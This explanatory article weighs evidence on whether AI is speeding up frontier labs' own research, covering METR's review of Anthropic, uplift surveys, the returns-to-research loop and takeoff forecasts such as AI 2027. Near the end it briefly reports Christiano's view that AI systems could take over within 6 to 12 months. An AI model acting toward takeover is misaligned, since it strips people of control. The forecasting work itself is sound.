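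Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code still implies an uplift of more than 2 if each line is worth as much as before. A simple calculation shows roughly why. If coding accounts for a third of the value of research work, and output follows the Cobb–Douglas formula, which is standard in economics and raises each input to the power of its share, then eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If the new code is worth only half as much per line, the gain falls to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

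Anthropic has since published a better measure, which covers whole pieces of work instead of lines of code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The measure doesn't show whether that work had been limiting the pace of research.

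In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

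That would be a fourfold increase in research labour only if the agents' work were as valuable as the people's. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI use is also becoming expensive. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads a cost of $7,500 a day from OpenAI's graph for a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use, double the figure five weeks earlier. OpenAI's real cost may be much lower, since that figure probably uses customer prices.

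### Asking the researchers

Some Anthropic staff estimate their own uplift in informal Slack polls by reacting to a message with an emoji. By October 2026, they were reporting an uplift of about 12.

METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey that had problems with its sample size, question wording and answer options. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubted that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he put the true uplift at about 1.55 times, and calculated that a real fourfold uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

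OpenAI asked a less direct question in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title: what would researchers give up to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2? The estimate for the median researcher was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, converts these answers into an uplift with a formula from Greenblatt's model:

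software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Losing 30% of its compute would slow the team's progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former speed. To make up for that, labour would have to become about 1.3 times as productive. The answer about staff leads to roughly the same number. In the model, a 1.3-fold uplift in labour productivity would make overall AI progress only 10% to 12% faster.

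Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would be better off losing 91% of its experimental compute, or 98% of its researchers, than losing its frontier models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison. He also suspects that asking people to state their speedup as a multiple encourages high answers, because someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

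The figure of 1.3 probably understates total uplift. GPT-5.2 was already a useful model, so the question leaves out whatever researchers had gained from AI up to that point. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher, though not by much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside study of this question on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. But Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access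 to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public. In their Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that during the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down.

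The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal benchmark index, the AECI. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their ability, in which case 1.9 may be too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own models may be the better guide.

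Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Naam found that, on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict.

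METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

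The assessment does show that Anthropic was more confident in public than in private. The public version of its report, in August, said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the speed-up just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

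### Other readings of the same graph

Estimates of the acceleration have risen as new models appeared. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces them from at least 1.5 in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in a later document, to METR's 1.9. A few recent models can therefore change the result noticeably. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far above earlier public models.

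So Anthropic may have made one large jump instead of speeding up. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a new family of larger models adds 14 points once. Scores would rise by 29 points that year, which looks like a doubling of the pace, but by only 15 points the year after. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could make this case. The internal models are evidence against it, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend after the jump.

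However, a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits the data quite well. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, and found that later scores rose 1.63 times as fast as earlier ones. If the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give the model time to affect research, the figure is 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

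The change may have other causes. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. The scores also have large margins of error, so some of the change may be noise.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which gave developers more progress for the same research effort. If so, AI models would have improved faster even if they had not helped researchers. Davidson still thinks AI has greatly increased the amount of research labour.

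Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence against a very large uplift. Its public models were well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the spring, but its newest Gemini models have closed much of the gap. He argues that if better internal AI were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker models should have found it hard to catch up. But Google has enormous computing resources, and its unreleased models may still be behind.

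Benchmark scores can mislead in either direction, so a measure that doesn't use them would help. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to check whether discoveries in cybersecurity, maths and algorithms were speeding up. Of the three, algorithms are the closest to AI research, whereas a burst of new proofs might show only that AI had become good at maths. Public records also miss the training methods that companies keep secret.

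### How much of the credit belongs to AI?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in experimental compute very likely contributed. When AI lets researchers write and launch experiments faster, the company has a good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice as much experimental compute as the old trend predicts makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any uplift from AI.

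Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, roughly divides the credit for the acceleration between research labour and compute. Suppose AI makes research labour K times as productive, and the company increases experimental compute by the same factor. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. If METR's 80% covers both effects, AI's direct contribution is 55% of that, or 44% of the total acceleration.

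Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). With a 44% share, AI's direct effect would be substantially smaller, at about 1.36 (2^0.44).

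The weak point is that Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it should have done. Chips are scarce, so the company may have had to take them from training runs or paying customers. If each extra chip cost more than the last, Anthropic would have bought fewer, and labour would account for more of the progress.

"Due to AI" also means somewhat different things in the two accounts. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI triggered the whole increase. But an acceleration that needed more chips is weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

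### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra starts from METR's estimate and works backwards to how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra arrives at about ten times as productive, in four steps:

1. **Overall progress has doubled because of AI.** Cotra takes METR's central estimate and assumes that AECI scores are a fair measure of general capability.
2. **Software has to speed up by more than a factor of 2.** Capability depends on both training compute and software, and training compute is still growing at its old rate. If each used to supply half of the progress, software must now advance three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
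3. **Labour has to speed up by the square of that.** She assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. She also assumes that experimental compute has stayed on its old trend. Researchers must then be between 4 and 9 times as productive.
4. **Ideas have become harder to find.** Anthropic has used up easy improvements faster than before, while its human workforce has grown at roughly the old rate. The uplift therefore has to be larger now than when the acceleration began, and she settles on about 10.

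The last step can change the estimate a lot. With β at 0.4, as in the earlier examples, one extra doubling of algorithmic efficiency beyond the old trend cuts the pace of progress by about a quarter. Under the square-root rule, labour has to rise by a further factor of about 1.7 to compensate, which would turn an uplift of 6 into one of about 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to every researcher having a team of ten. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

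The third step is the most doubtful because it depends on how much experimental compute Anthropic has. The table shows the uplift needed under three assumptions about compute, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. All three cases use Cotra's assumption that labour and compute are equally important.

| Speed-up in software progress | Compute on its old trend | Compute at twice its old trend | Compute rises as much as labour |
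|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |

If Anthropic doubled its experimental compute relative to the old trend, the necessary uplift is half as large. If compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, an uplift of 2 or 3 would be enough, plus whatever is needed to offset ideas getting harder to find.

The square-root rule also assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of software progress while compute stayed on trend, so a 2.5-fold speed-up would require extra compute. If labour and compute were strong substitutes, a smaller uplift would be enough for the same speed-up.

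Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but notes that it is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement would be more persuasive if the 12 came from timed work instead of emoji polls. Her calculation also depends heavily on how much experimental compute Anthropic added during the year, and the company could resolve that question by publishing the amount.

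## Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, according to the most careful published calculation, by Cunningham and colleagues, although several of its inputs are little better than guesses. Their figures imply that the loop has about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Other plausible inputs put it well below 60%, or slightly above the threshold.

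### How researchers estimate r

The answer depends partly on r, the returns to research. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

The top half of this fraction is hard to measure because software progress includes new abilities as well as efficiency gains. Efficiency is easier to measure. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell 18-fold, halving about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson give ChatGPT as an example of progress that is harder to quantify. It was a version of GPT-3.5 that was better at conversation and had an easy-to-use interface, and nobody knows how many doublings those improvements count as. Leaving such gains out makes the estimate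 of r too low.

Even estimates of efficiency alone disagree widely. A common estimate for language models is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. Another, which covers the whole development process, is that the compute needed falls to a tenth each year. But Tadepalli calculates from work by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements which help equally at every scale made models only about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, these three estimates give r values of about 1.3, 2.6 and 0.1, respectively.

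Research effort is also hard to measure. It combines people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, and each should count in proportion to its share of spending. Companies don't publish those shares. Outsiders can estimate total staff, which has grown two- to threefold a year at the leading laboratories, but not every employee is a researcher. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.25 when effort is measured by staff growing 2.4-fold a year, and 0.92 when it is measured by the stock of chips. The choice of measure can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

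The compute used to run AI researchers is the research input changing fastest, and there is almost no data on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A ratio based on steady growth may no longer describe a company whose research inputs are changing this quickly.

### What the estimates show

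Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded in March 2025 that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill estimated r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Erdil and colleagues had found a lower value for computer chess in 2024. The table shows these estimates alongside those from Davidson and Houlden and from Tadepalli.

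| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

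Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates are also not independent, since they draw on much of the same data about a few fields. An r above 1 would mean that progress accelerates once AI does all the research, if nothing else limits it, but not that today's partly automated loop sustains itself.

Tadepalli also estimates the return on capability, meaning how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do. His central value is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. For the central value, he assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, a figure he derives from the lengths of 96 METR tasks. If real research contains more long projects than METR's tests, each doubling automates less. At the low end of his range, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work.

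Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, producing an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence and left out experimental compute. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

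### From r to the strength of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop would sustain itself at AI's current level of usefulness. It does if:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which makes the last term about 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). They set r at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

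The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort. If r is 1, this is just enough to double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

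To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then:

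1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A loop this weak can still speed up progress a lot. If training compute stays fixed while the people and chips used for research keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of strength 0.6 eventually makes software progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5). But if those outside inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

### How easily the result changes

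With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.9 for language models, the loop's strength rises from 0.6 to about 1.1, just enough for it to sustain itself. If efficiency really improves tenfold a year while research inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the strength is about 1.2. With the r from chess, the strength is about 0.5.

The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies only to people's work, not to research as a whole. Greenblatt's model gives labour a weight of 0.55, which lowers the loop's strength to about 0.3. Even an r of 1.9 would then raise it only to about 0.6. The survey and the benchmark gap also involve different models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, so 16 points may not be the right gap.

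However, the 9% figure is an average over 16 points, which can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest few points could therefore be worth much more than 9% each, and the next few even more.

The 6.5 figure depends on better algorithms being as useful as more compute. They may not be if many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because those gains would add fewer ECI points with a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, people or AI could look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as many university laboratories already do.

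The same paper suggests a way to estimate the middle term without surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that a one-point gain in ECI is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this helps depends on the share of the research budget spent running them. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be at least half if r is 1, or 27% to 54% if r is 1.9. Companies don't publish the share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising quickly from a low level.

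### The case that the loop is far too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a science-fiction author and technology forecaster, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate refers to the same model and implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.6 above. He expects AI to keep improving far faster than almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

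A low value of r is unlikely to explain the difference. With a 9% gain per point, r would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.35, lower than any central estimate in the table. A lower uplift explains it much more easily. If researchers had become only 1.55 times as productive by spring 2026, as Greenblatt estimated, instead of four times, each ECI point would have raised their productivity by less than 3%. The loop would then be about 5.6 times too weak to sustain itself if this uplift applied to all of research, and about 10 times too weak if it applied only to labour.

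Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research, that further progress would need exponentially more money and compute, and that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

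But rising costs don't show that the loop is too weak. The growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and an r of 1.9 is compatible with steadily rising costs. The loop can sustain itself if better AI adds research effort faster than the required effort grows. Naam's evidence that AI handles only short stretches of research is a stronger objection, because it suggests that better models add little effort.

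Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research also has answers that a program can check, and many easy gains for a system that is persistent and knows many fields. If he is right, the usefulness of each ECI point could jump, and an average over the past two years would be a poor guide.

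Some evidence goes against Patel's comparison, even on a task with a clear score. METR tested how much an AI agent could speed up the training of a small language model for a given amount of money. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, published in July, and newer models may keep finding improvements longer. But if each generation of AI quickly uses up the improvements it can find, more copies of it will add little.

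### What the November evidence changes

Naam had seen no acceleration in September, but METR has found that Anthropic's benchmark scores now rise about 1.9 times as fast as before, which weakens one of his arguments. Mowshowitz also reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. But a doubling doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because a loop of strength 0.6 could eventually produce one with help from growing outside inputs.

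The 9% depends on how much uplift has risen for each point of capability, so a higher uplift alone doesn't increase it. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 14.5 points between April and October. The table shows what different estimates of uplift would imply, assuming that a point on Anthropic's internal index is roughly equivalent to an ECI point.

| Uplift in spring | Uplift in October | Gain per point | Loop strength with r at 1 | Loop strength with r at 1.9 |
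|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, from the staff survey | 12, from staff polls | 8% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.55, from Greenblatt | 10, from Cotra | 14% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.55, from Greenblatt | 3, if experimental compute rose as much as labour | 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Although the staff estimated that uplift tripled, their estimates give a slightly weaker loop than before because capability also rose quickly. The middle row gives the strongest loop because it combines a sceptical estimate for spring with a high one for October. Two people using different methods could easily disagree by that much even if nothing had really changed. If uplift applies only to labour, with a weight of 0.55, all the strengths fall by nearly half and none reaches 1.

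So the November evidence makes a very weak loop less likely, but it doesn't show that the 9% has risen. It also leaves open whether uplift measures research effort at all. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same models may have similar ideas. In that case, staff could be right about their own output while the laboratory as a whole gained much less.

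### Data that would narrow the range

According to Tadepalli, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24%. Companies could help by publishing the training compute of their models since 2024, which outsiders now have to guess.

For the rest of r, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on research each year and how they divide it between staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers. Total spending would need a price index alongside it, because compute gets cheaper every year while salaries don't. As an easy first step, a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

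The loop depends on how much a better model adds to research effort, but most studies compare working with AI to working without it. A company could measure the effect of a better model directly by randomly assigning similar research teams to models several ECI points apart and comparing how much useful research they finish.

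## How long might a takeoff last, and how far might it go?

In most published models, the fast part of a takeoff starts when AI can do all AI research and lasts between a few months and a few years. The models differ mainly in how much automation speeds up research at first, whether progress then accelerates, and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so all of the models rely partly on guesses.

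### Davidson and Houlden's three inputs

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all of a company's AI research while its stock of chips stays fixed. They run the model many times, each time drawing three inputs at random from plausible ranges, and count the outcomes.

One input is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. Their range is 2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle. The speed-up would be much smaller than the growth in the research workforce, because the compute for experiments would not grow with it. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person one working day. From this, Chan and colleagues calculate a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers,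 give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. With the exponent of 0.28 from the earlier worked example, ten thousand times as much labour would make software progress only 13 times as fast.

The other two inputs are r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6 with a central value of 1.2, and the distance to the ceiling. Because r falls evenly to zero as software approaches the ceiling, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then stops accelerating. If the ceiling were a billionfold gain away, or about 30 doublings, this would happen after five doublings. If r started at 3.6, it would happen after about 22.

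Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which they attribute half to software and half to compute. Software alone would therefore have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress. A constant eightfold speed-up would achieve this in nine months. Fitting ten years into one would require software to average 20 times its old pace, which would take either a very large initial speed-up or strong acceleration afterwards.

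### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028.

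AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the takeoff into milestones. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long people would need to make the software improvements without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The table shows the speed-ups they assumed.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 times |
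| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the job of the best human AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best people | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task vastly better than the best people | 2,000 times |

By the forecasters' median estimates, people working without AI or additional compute would need well over a century to complete all these steps, including 95 years for the last one. At 250 times the human pace, the last step would take four and a half months, and at 2,000 times it would take 17 days.

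The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises these speed-ups, and its author could not make sense of the argument for the 95 years. For research to run 250 times faster, no more than 0.4% of the original work can still go at human speed, and for it to run 2,000 times faster, no more than 0.05% can. If bottlenecks held the speed-up at 25 times, the last step would take nearly four years.

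### How the forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced this method in December 2025. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. After that, progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration fades and AI needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

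Using the model, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, calculated a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it would do so within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. That still left a 40% chance of a takeoff lasting more than three years.

The same revision moved the model's median date for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

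The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added the time needed to retrain models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also allowed for unforeseen delays by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, that the step from an automated coder to AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task take at least six months. He also capped takeoff length in many simulations, because automated chip-making would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

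### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation with the standard growth model, assuming full automation and no shortage of compute or data. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, with central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9, average to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76).

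For progress to become ten times faster, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39). Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take roughly five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard model assumes that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.43, r would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 37 months.

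Another assumption makes the estimate too slow. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up progress immediately. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take 17 days, and progress would pass ten times today's pace within about two weeks. The two papers' estimates of when this happens would then differ by more than a year, mostly because of their different assumptions about the pace on the first day.

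### Extrapolations since November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled led several forecasters to expect an earlier takeoff. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, but listed reasons this could be wrong, including mistaken estimates, new bottlenecks and a decision by the companies to stop.

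Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project tried several methods of predicting when AI will be able to replace all human AI researchers.

| What they extrapolated | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
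| The uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This implies a substantial chance that AI with that capability will arrive within months of the first system.

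The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic. Staff may overstate their uplift. The February date also becomes later if the simulations have to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It could not confidently explain why its August model had been so wrong.

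Davidson is more cautious. He thinks METR's findings show that better models add much more research labour than he would have expected from the rise in benchmark scores, which amounted to about two years of ordinary progress over the period METR studied. But he learned much less about whether extra labour can keep speeding up progress when compute is fixed. The doubling counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

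Tadepalli adds that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so we can't infer from its findings how soon superhuman AI researchers would lead to AI that surpasses experts in other fields. He doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027.

Christiano was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, so his change of mind is the most striking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports that Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

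### How far could software improve?

Today's software is probably far from its limits. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models train on, so much more efficient learning must be physically possible, although people also learn from their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, but a lot of it comes from software.

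Nobody has a good estimate of the total gain available. Davidson and Houlden mainly asked people how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson later agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

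Ord points out that an explosion could stop at any of several ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of technology.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm.
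- **Training data.** A very intelligent system may still lack skills that nobody has recorded in a form it can learn from.
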